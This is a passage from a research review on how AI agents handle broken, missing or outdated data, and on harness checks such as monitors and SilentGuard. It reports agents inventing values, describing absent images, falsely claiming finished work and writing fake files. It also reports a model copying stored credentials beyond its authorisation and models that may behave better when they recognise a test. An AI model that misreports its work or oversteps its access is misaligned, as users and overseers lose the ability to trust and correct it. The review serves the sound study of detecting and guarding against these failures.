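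In the earlier sales example, an agent added up half a table and reported $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts damaged data on first contact and bases its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, which is evidence against another explanation they considered, that agents invent an answer after several failed retries. A repeat would have returned the same damaged data, but the low number of repeats is evidence that the agents didn't recognise a problem.

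To isolate the effect of a reply's content, they kept the point of failure fixed and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. Partial data, such as half a sales table, still contains numbers an agent can add up. In Sethi and colleagues' test, truncated replies ended before the requested value and left the model nothing to report, which explains why truncation seemed so harmless there.

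Written reasoning seems to help agents notice missing data. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning, the share of correct answers barely changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. In Kraishan's study, reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, but the models were also trained differently. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning, so their result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

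Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. Most of the improvement came from faults with an error message. Fabrication went from 38% to 40% with partial data, where an agent may believe it has the full table and so see no failure to report.

### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor combines ordinary code with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared in a run, the model reviews every later step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times. The monitor also checks the final answer:

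1. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. A different result leads to a rejection.
2. For other answers, code looks for the main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
4. In the remaining cases, the model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

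A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which can revise it once, so a mistaken rejection does less harm. Using code for most of the checking also matters. An early version only asked a model whether the answer was a fabrication, and it rejected almost as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46).

The full monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the check for a changed question, 54.7% of answers were correct and fabrication was 13.4%. The share of correct answers more than doubled for the smaller Llama model but fell by 5.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, although that model also fabricated less. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps. Most of those calls went to reviewing steps, so using the code checks alone would require far fewer calls.

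The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with that fault, because no error appeared. The check on totals can't catch the $32,000 either, because it adds up the same half of the table and gets the same result. The agent's answer is consistent with everything it received, but a separate count of the rows in the database could reveal the missing rows.

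### Images that never arrived

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to circuit diagrams, without attaching any images. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image with no sign of doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average.

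The descriptions could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the Texas licence plate BYR 3342. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with the sort of detail a pathologist would look for.

Common prompt instructions made this worse. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Developers often write such an instruction in advance, so it would still be in the prompt when an upload fails. Models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through their APIs, but stating that the message had one attachment largely removed the difference.

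Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were more common in total, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so the test is closer to a failed upload than to a user forgetting the picture.

High accuracy is not evidence that a model received an image. In a study by Asadi and colleagues, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks without any images. Some of that is luck. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70% with images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, and it beat both the leading image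 models and radiologists on a held-out test. Luck can't explain that result. The wording of the questions evidently revealed many of the answers, as it probably did for the driving models that scored as well on black images as on clean ones.

A model can also ignore an image that did arrive. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), the output alone can't reveal this, so the study compares a model's responses with and without the image. If the responses are much the same, the image probably had little influence. This comparison is only an indirect measure, because a correct answer may be the same with or without the image.

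Ordinary software can catch the simplest version of this fault by checking whether a request contains an image. An image that is blank or belongs to another patient is harder to detect. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten models to decline in such cases. Mirage rates fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%, and mirages from blank images disappeared. The remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right general kind. The training also made the models sometimes decline to answer questions about valid images.

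### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for honestly admitting this. Some tasks had broken tools, some lacked an image or another important input, and some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as no network access. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive for gpt-5-thinking and for o3, its earlier reasoning model.

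| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable questions, the model correctly declined to answer only 53%, up from 44%. The gap between OpenAI's 9% and the mirage study's results may have a similar explanation. Asadi and colleagues used many kinds of image, and their test counted any confident description of a missing image. They also ran GPT-5 with different reasoning settings, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

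By March 2026, OpenAI was also estimating deception from conversations like those of real users, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI has the new model rewrite the last response in past conversations, then labels the result automatically. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, with a 10% drop in concealed uncertainty. These figures are more relevant to everyday use than a test with every image removed, but they don't cover missing images, because OpenAI excluded conversations that contained images.

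In OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took serious actions that users hadn't authorised, though such actions were still rare. In one case, a job couldn't read its files in cloud storage, so the model found stored login credentials and copied them to another machine. An agent that can't get its data may therefore do something worse than invent it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

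### False reports of finished work

Agents that have to act as well as answer can also claim work they didn't do. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that involved reading or downloading a file, and made that step fail. They counted a response as honest if it mentioned the failure or disclosed the real source of its information.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
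|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file-reading tools | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File without the needed information | Answered without saying so | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| Unreadable file beside a similar one | Secretly used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| No download tool | Created a fake file | 22.3% | 5.0–42.5% |
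| File that doesn't exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0.0–82.5% |
| File that doesn't exist online | Created a fake file | 45.0% | 0.0–70.0% |

Most seriously, agents wrote fake documents such as medical records, saved them under the requested names, and then analysed them as if they were the originals. The fake-file rates exclude files that an agent labelled as synthetic. GPT-5 consistently labelled its files this way, so its rate was low. It always reported that the nonexistent file was missing, but it didn't mention the failed download in 72.5% of tasks in which only the download tool was missing.

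The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' study returned error messages, yet most agents didn't report them. In Sethi and colleagues' test, by contrast, error messages almost eliminated dishonest answers. The agent framework is unlikely to explain the difference, because Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after errors when they tested the prompt from the same framework, smolagents. The form of the questions probably matters more, since many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required a fixed format, such as choosing one of several options, which leaves little room to report a problem.

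Removing the format requirement for three of the models lowered the share of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Strict formats help software read an agent's output, but they seem to hide failures unless they include a way to report one. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, cutting dishonest responses from 64–83% to 25–50%.

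Agents also falsely claim success when nobody has broken their tools. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from the public benchmark tau2-bench, in which eight model families handled flights, shop orders and phone problems. In 616 of them, the agent failed but ended by saying the work was done, for example by reporting a refund that never happened. These false successes made up 36% of the failed runs and 6% of all runs.

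False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the phone tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the device. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but the phone tasks differ in other ways too and produced only 15 false successes. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Advani found that the Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

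On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks such as payments and shopping, agents record in a database whether they succeeded. They recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that Advani analysed, excluding runs with no recorded status and agents that always record success. The models were also much older than those on the other benchmark, so comparing the two benchmarks isn't a fair way to compare settings.

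Language models used as judges were bad at spotting these claims. Advani tested five of them on the customer-service conversations. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the best judge scored 0.64, and giving it the correct task specification did not help (0.63). The judges seemed to treat confident closing words as evidence of success. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases scored 0.83 on new tasks. Reviewing the 10% of conversations it scored as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms, and the classifier did much worse when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse.

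### Is this deception or error?

Researchers define deception differently. Guo and colleagues use the word whenever the final report makes the run look more successful than it was. By that definition, the agent that reported $32,000 was deceptive, although it had no sign that rows were missing. OpenAI's narrower definition requires the response to misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. In ordinary usage, a deceiver also knows that a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. Guo and colleagues don't claim that agents deceive in this ordinary sense. They suggest that agents have learned to produce answers that look complete and may treat an error message as a minor glitch.

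Advani's label doesn't show what the agent knew either. It depends on whether the run failed and how the last message was worded. An agent that cancels the wrong booking and truthfully says it cancelled a booking can still count as a false success. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the false-success labels in a sample, but they were checking whether the label fit the run, not what the agent knew.

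The best evidence that an agent knew about a problem is a record that it recognised the problem before giving the false answer. Some of Guo and colleagues' cases include such a record. One agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. OpenAI describes an even clearer case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. These are hard to call honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues' agents also stated the correct value in their reasoning and then gave the tool's wrong value, usually without a warning.

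Missing images are harder to classify, because the model may not have recognised that the request contains no image. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 questions about missing images, with and without telling it that the image was missing and that it should guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when it was told. If the model had already been treating the image as missing, telling it so should have made less difference, so the drop is some evidence that it had mistakenly answered as if the image were there. But the instruction to guess may also have changed its answers, and the comparison covers only one model.

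Sethi and colleagues' status line may have worked because the model had already detected the failure but lacked an acceptable way to report it, or because the required line made the model check the reply for the first time. Comparing the model's reasoning with and without the status line could help distinguish these explanations. In either case, one added instruction would probably not stop a model that was firmly aiming to mislead the user.

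To test for intent, researchers need to change the consequences of honesty while keeping the failure the same. They could run the same broken download with a user who can open the file and with one who can't, and vary whether admitting failure lowers the agent's score. They could then ask the agent directly whether the download worked. If the agent makes more false reports when the user can't check, and repeats them under direct questioning while its reasoning acknowledges the failure, intent is the better explanation. If the false reports disappear once the answer format includes "not available", a habit of filling in the requested answer is the better explanation. Guo and colleagues' format test partly supports habit, but each of the three models still left about half or more of the failures unreported.

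Even a test like that would depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, which can be a poor guide to its final response. In OpenAI's tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised that the tools were unavailable and sometimes planned to say so, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss this. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples, and Apollo Research couldn't rule out that the model behaves worse elsewhere.

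The remedy depends on whether the agent can tell that data is missing. An agent that unknowingly added up half a table needed outside evidence that rows were missing, and an instruction to be honest did not help. The agent that recorded "Dose found: None" already had evidence of the failure, so it needed training or a prompt that made reporting it an acceptable answer.

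## Can agents tell that their information has gone out of date?

An agent can also mislead a user with data that was correct when the agent read it but has since gone out of date. A stale value looks the same as it did when it was true, whereas a corrupted value is wrong from the start and may look odd. The agent can judge whether a value is stale only by its age and how quickly values of that kind change.

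Suppose a fact changes at random at an average rate λ. The chance that it still holds after time t is e^(−λt), so refreshing it is worthwhile when

cost of refreshing < (1 − e^(−λt)) × loss from acting on an old value

For example, if a shop's system changes an order's collection date every ten days on average, and an agent read the date five days ago, then λ is 0.1 per day, λt is 0.5, and the chance that the date has changed is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If a wasted trip costs the customer $20, a refresh is worthwhile if it costs less than $7.87. If a plan depends on three such dates that change independently, the chance that all three still hold is e^(−1.5), or about 22%.

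This model assumes that a refresh returns the current value and that a change is equally likely at any moment. Many facts instead change on a schedule. For example, an appointment is certain to be over after its date. The agent also needs to know t and have some idea of λ. A language model may not know t, because a conversation without timestamps looks the same whether the user replied after a minute or a month.

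### Do models take elapsed time into account?

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models call a tool again when people think they should. In each of its 1,864 conversations, an agent used a tool and the user later asked something that the earlier result could answer. The conversations covered 76 settings, from university degree requirements to live auctions. Each conversation had three versions, which differed only in the time gap before the last question. The gaps averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours in the fastest-changing settings, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months in the slowest.

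At least five people judged whether the model should answer each version directly or call the tool, and they could mark either preference as slight. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which people clearly favoured one choice. They scored each model by averaging how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when people didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

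Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With the date and time at the start of every message, none scored above 65%, even though the test left out the cases that people found difficult. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, including when people thought it unnecessary.

Calculating the elapsed time doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since scores rose by four points at most when the messages also stated it directly, as in "2 minutes passed". Models called tools more often in longer conversations even when similar amounts of time had passed, so they may use the number of messages as a rough measure of time. The reasoning of the Qwen3 models contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

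A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few other models. Cheng and colleagues also used preference training on five models of up to 8 billion parameters. After training on 50 of the settings, all five improved greatly on the other 26. These scores measure agreement with people, though, and the study didn't weigh the burden of a tool call against the harm of a wrong answer, so a model that disagreed with the majority didn't necessarily make the worse choice.

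Agents can also look up the date and then fail to use it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of events, such as a health check on 6 May with notes about fasting beforehand. In that example, the user returned on 5 June and asked how to plan the evening. The models reliably called a clock tool and often noted in their reasoning that the date had passed, but many still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

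When Su and colleagues gave models the current date, the event date and a statement of whether the event had passed, the models stopped treating the event as upcoming, but they often assumed that the user had attended. Telling models how much time had passed helped much less in Cheng and colleagues' test, probably because a model that knows three hours have passed still has to judge how fast the information changes. A model told that an appointment has passed has much less to work out.

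### Old and new facts in the same memory

Sometimes an agent has received new information that makes an older memory obsolete, but nobody has pointed this out. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such scenarios and hid each one in a long chat history. In some, the new information directly replaces the old fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland flat. In others, the effect is indirect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

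Each scenario has three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second presupposes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that depends on the update, such as one for a commuting plan for this week. The table gives the share of correct responses, with direct changes before the slash and indirect ones after it.

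| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

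A model can recognise that a memory is outdated and still fail to act on the update. For direct changes, Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of the outdated facts when asked, but handled only 39% of the ordinary requests correctly. Models did worst when the user assumed the old fact was still true, which is a serious weakness because people often make this assumption without noticing.

CUPMEM is Chao and colleagues' own memory system. When new information arrives, a language model reviews the related memories and marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. Later answers can rely only on memories that passed this review. CUPMEM greatly improved GPT-4o mini's results on the first two questions, but the gap between recognising a change and acting on it remained. With direct changes, it recognised 91% of the outdated facts and handled 32% of the ordinary requests.

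Every scenario contains an outdated memory, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system discards memories that are still valid. Some of the indirect cases are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved, but the user could also be on holiday.

An obsolete fact can mislead a model even when the prompt also contains the new one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. They tested 74 questions in two versions. The first version had the newest fact and three unrelated statements, and the second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete fact. Between the first version and the second, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B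 and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 wrong answers gave the obsolete value.

The obsolete values were often true in the real world, while the updates were invented. One update replaced Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, with Thomas Kyd. The models may therefore have been relying on what they learned in training, and the drop could be smaller for facts they have never seen before, such as a user's address.

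Models seem to have more trouble finding the competing versions of a fact than choosing the newest one. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) used the same benchmark and had GPT-4o mini list every stored version of the relevant fact before code picked the newest. With the longest history, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Accuracy was also 82% when the model picked from the list itself. On a second benchmark, built from chat histories, the method scored 26 out of 45 and direct answering scored 29, so the gain may be limited to memories with clear version numbers.

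### Changes between the decision and the action

Information that is current when an agent makes a decision can be out of date by the time the decision takes effect. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a power cut that will start at 19:50 and affect everything supplied by one substation. The restaurant is in that substation's area, but the notice doesn't mention the restaurant.

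When an agent acts on a fact, the fact's age is the time between reading it and deciding, plus the time between deciding and acting. Refreshing the fact before the decision can remove only the first delay. If the second delay is g and the fact changes at rate λ, the chance that the fact still holds when the agent acts is at most e^(−λg). For the record that changes every ten days, that chance is at most about 90% if the decision takes effect a day later.

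Merimi and colleagues have the agent list, when it makes a decision, the events that would spoil its plan. Software checks incoming news against this list and sends any match to the agent while the decision can still be changed. The researchers tested this on 128 invented decisions, half of which needed to change.

| What the software compares with the news | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered, out of 96 |
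|---|---|---|
| The decision and its stated reasons | 62% | 17 |
| The same, plus all background facts | 100% | 89 |
| The same, plus watch conditions instead of background facts | 92% | 20 |

Once a decisive notice arrived, the models changed the decision at least 90% of the time. With watch conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right final choice in 91.4% of cases, compared with 50% when it received no news. Qwen3-235B reached 64.1% and Ministral 8B 61.7%, largely because they also abandoned good plans. When a disruption would end before the activity began, both dropped the plan in all 16 cases, while Claude kept it every time.

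These tests gave the agent the background facts that linked each substation to a district. A real assistant may never have looked up such facts, and it can't write a watch condition for a dependency it doesn't know about.

### Screens that change before the click

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots have the same problem on a scale of seconds. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the gap between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2. As with delayed observations in reinforcement learning, the agent responds correctly to what it observed, but the screen may have changed since then.

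*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes four timing failures. The agent may miss a change completely, ignore a newer screenshot, commit to a correct action just before the screen changes, or act after the deadline. Measuring only the total response time doesn't show which one occurred.

Chen and Wang built five small tasks, including clicking a drifting balloon and typing a code that expires. Qwen3.8-27B clicked the balloon every time when the screen paused until it acted. When the balloon kept drifting at 8 pixels a second, the model met the deadline but missed every time. Chen and Wang then compared three ways of handling a change that happens while the model is still working. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials.

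| Change on the screen | Keep the planned action | Run the model again | Update only the position or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps once and stops | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Running the model again works if the screen stays still afterwards. If it keeps changing, the second run can add as much as 6.1 seconds, and the new answer is out of date as well. With the slowly drifting balloon in the first row, the agent went from always succeeding to always failing when the model was run again. Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate update for each task. Such an update also can't help when the action itself becomes wrong, as when a signal to buy shares changes to a signal to sell.

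An agent that looks only once per step can miss an event. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, captured the screen and sound between steps and had the model keep written notes of what it saw. This raised success on 100 changing browser tasks by up to 48 percentage points. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) addresses late actions with responses prepared in advance, which help only with events the agent foresaw.

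### Which remedy suits which case?

Timestamps are easy to add, but they show only how much time has passed. The model still has to judge how quickly things change, which most models did badly in Cheng and colleagues' test. When the relevant date is known, ordinary software can do more by adding an explicit statement that the event has passed.

An expiry date builds the rate of change into the record. Solving the refresh rule for time gives

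t = −ln(1 − cost / loss) / λ

For the collection date, this is 2.4 hours if a refresh costs 1% of the loss, and about 25 hours if it costs 10%. A single expiry date won't suit every use, because the loss depends on what the agent does with the value. For example, an outdated address matters less for a greeting card than for a delivery of medicine.

Models also don't reliably respect expiry dates. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with items such as session tokens, which grant access for a limited time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 77.8%, though errors in copying the items also lower the score.

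Re-reading just before acting makes most sense when the action is irreversible, because the possible loss is large and the check takes only one extra reading. Xu's version compares the screen with the earlier screenshot immediately before each click, which takes less than 0.1 seconds. It can't detect a change that leaves the screen looking the same. If it simply blocked the click after any change, the agent could also never click a moving balloon, so the check would need to be combined with an update like Chen and Wang's. For a dinner booking, the agent has to re-read while it can still change the plan, and it can learn of changes after that only from later news.

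Invalidating old entries when new ones arrive keeps obsolete facts away from the model, which Poikarayil and colleagues' results suggest is valuable. But the system first has to detect the conflict. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, found the old entry in 60.5% of cases when it stored the new information, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Invalidation also can't replace expiry dates, because it does nothing when information goes out of date and no new entry arrives, as with the health check whose date had passed.

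Always keeping the latest entry is risky too, because that entry may be wrong. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports put the same object in different places and nothing showed which was right. A memory that keeps only the latest report loses the disagreement and is right only by chance. A memory that kept both reports flagged the conflict every time, and gave the right answer in 97.9% of cases once later evidence had settled it. The rule-based system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) made 45% and 68% fewer wrong overwrites on two benchmarks than always keeping the latest entry, but it left more conflicts undecided. An agent can handle an undecided conflict by rereading the source.

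## What can the software around the model check and enforce?

The harness can send a source related queries and check whether the answers are consistent. Repeating the same query doesn't help if the source returns the same wrong answer every time. The harness can also withhold a result that fails the check, which matters because agents often report suspect results even after a warning.

### Silent faults in public research services

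Dip and colleagues tested 15 public services, most of which researchers use to look up things like genes, chemicals, species or papers. They sent each one a query with no filter, a query with the documented filter, and two or three with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a normal success status. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148, which is 691 times the correct count of 4,225. The smallest error, 18,185 instead of 11,212 from the wildlife sightings database iNaturalist, would be harder to spot.

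Services also gave normal-looking replies to two other mistakes. Six of the 14 services that Dip and colleagues could test for this returned fewer records per page than the query requested, with no error. Three ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. In total, 11 of the 15 services silently mishandled at least one mistake. As in the survey by Li and colleagues, the mistakes were deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often agents run into these faults.

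### Checking a filtered count

Dip and colleagues built a system called SilentGuard, which runs in the harness and tests results against rules that any correct service must satisfy. Its main rule is that the records matching a condition and the records not matching it must add up to the total. For human liver samples, the rule is:

count(human and liver) + count(human and not liver) = count(human)

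Suppose a database holds 120 human samples, of which 30 are liver. To check a query for human liver samples, the harness itself sends two more, one for human samples that are not liver and one for all human samples. A working service returns 30, 90 and 120, and the first two counts add up to the third. A service that ignores the liver filter returns 120 for all three, so the counts don't add up. Without the extra queries, the first reply of 120 would look normal. The harness repeats the test for each condition, so a question with three conditions needs six extra queries.

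A fault can pass this check if it affects all the queries consistently. Suppose the service matches only the start of each entry, and 12 of the other samples are labelled "liver organoid". It returns 42 for liver and 78 for not liver, which add up to 120, so the harness accepts the wrong count of 42. Dip and colleagues also built a service that adjusted its replies to keep the sums correct, and the check caught at most 2.8% of its false counts. The check also can't detect when the agent has left out a condition.

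The rule can fail even when the count is correct. If five of the 120 samples have no recorded tissue, some databases leave them out of both groups, so the groups add up to 30 + 85 = 115 instead of 120. Totals that the service estimates, or that change between queries, cause the same problem. The rule held in all 25 queries that Dip and colleagues tried on live services, but that is a small sample.

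If the result is a list, the harness can test whether every record matches the filter. It can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. In the survey, this caught 26 of the 28 filter names that services ignored. If the service publishes its list of parameters, the harness can reject a query with an unknown parameter before sending it. Of 84 documented operations in 13 public services, 61 allowed at least one exact check on the result.

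### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues studied what makes an agent act on a failed check. They gave seven open-weight models 36 counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 invented records. The catalogue returned only a count, so an agent couldn't check a filter by reading the records. They ran the tasks with no fault and with six kinds of silent fault, such as ignoring a filter, capping the total at five, or treating "and" as "or". Each fault repeated on every call.

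In the first test, another language model judged each result. The judge received either the request and reply alone or those plus the results of the count check. The harness either passed the verdict to the agent as advice or enforced it by withholding the count. The table shows how often the agents' final answers were wrong.

| What the judge received | Verdict as advice | Harness enforced the verdict |
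|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Request, reply and count check | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The count check and enforcement each had almost no effect alone. Without the check, the judge had no evidence of the fault. With the check but no enforcement, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but agents ignored the advice and reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

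The agents did respond to warnings in other ways. After a warning from an early version of the check, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs with no fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Yang and colleagues' agents, which had only their own doubts to rely on, included a caveat in their answers far less often. A caveat helps a person reading the answer, but not a program that extracts only the number.

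Dip and colleagues then compared ways of acting on a failed count check without a judge:

| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and allowed it to abstain | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

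Allowing the model to say that it could not determine the count made the biggest difference, much like the retrieval status line that Sethi and colleagues tested. But when the prompt gave this permission without the check's evidence, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. The effect of permission also varied widely across models, whereas withholding the count worked for all seven.

SilentGuard enforces the count check in three steps:

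1. If a result fails the check, the harness repeats the call once.
2. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the count. It tells the agent to try a different query or say that the count cannot be determined.
3. The harness accepts a final count only from a query that passed the check and had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

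Removing the failed count matters, because a version that left it visible but accepted only counts that passed the check still gave 8.8% wrong answers. In about half of these, the agent had kept trying queries until one passed, then reported that query's count.

Three newer OpenAI models had the same problem. The table shows the wrong answers they gave when there was a fault, including in a test where the model had to run the count check itself.

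| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | Model runs the check | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 6.9% | 1.4% |

Without a guard, Sol gave the most wrong answers, but it responded well to a warning. Having the models run the check themselves nearly eliminated wrong answers but cut their average accuracy on tasks with no fault from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they mostly refused to answer. With SilentGuard, that accuracy was 98.1%. These runs were on the internal platform of the biotech company Genentech, whose policy prevents the release of the logs.

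### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. When a fault was present, it reduced the seven open-weight models' correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended without a count. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from one fault, in which the service ignored "not" in queries. Under that fault, the agent's original count was usually right, but the fault broke the queries used to check it, so the harness withheld the correct count.

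The 1.7% error rate also applies only to faults the researchers had in mind when they designed the system. After fixing the design, they wrote six new faults and ran 36 tasks with each, using the harness without a model.

| Harness | Wrong | Correct | No count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 61.1% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| SilentGuard | 24.5% | 19.0% | 56.5% |
| Automatic repair | 47.2% | 36.6% | 16.2% |

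All of SilentGuard's wrong answers here came from faults that passed the count check. A version with automatic repair recalculates a failed count by another route and releases the new count if it passes its own check. This worked well on the original faults, with 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones, but on the new faults it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified. The same fault probably affected both routes. A wrong count marked as verified may be worse than an ordinary error because the user has less reason to check it.

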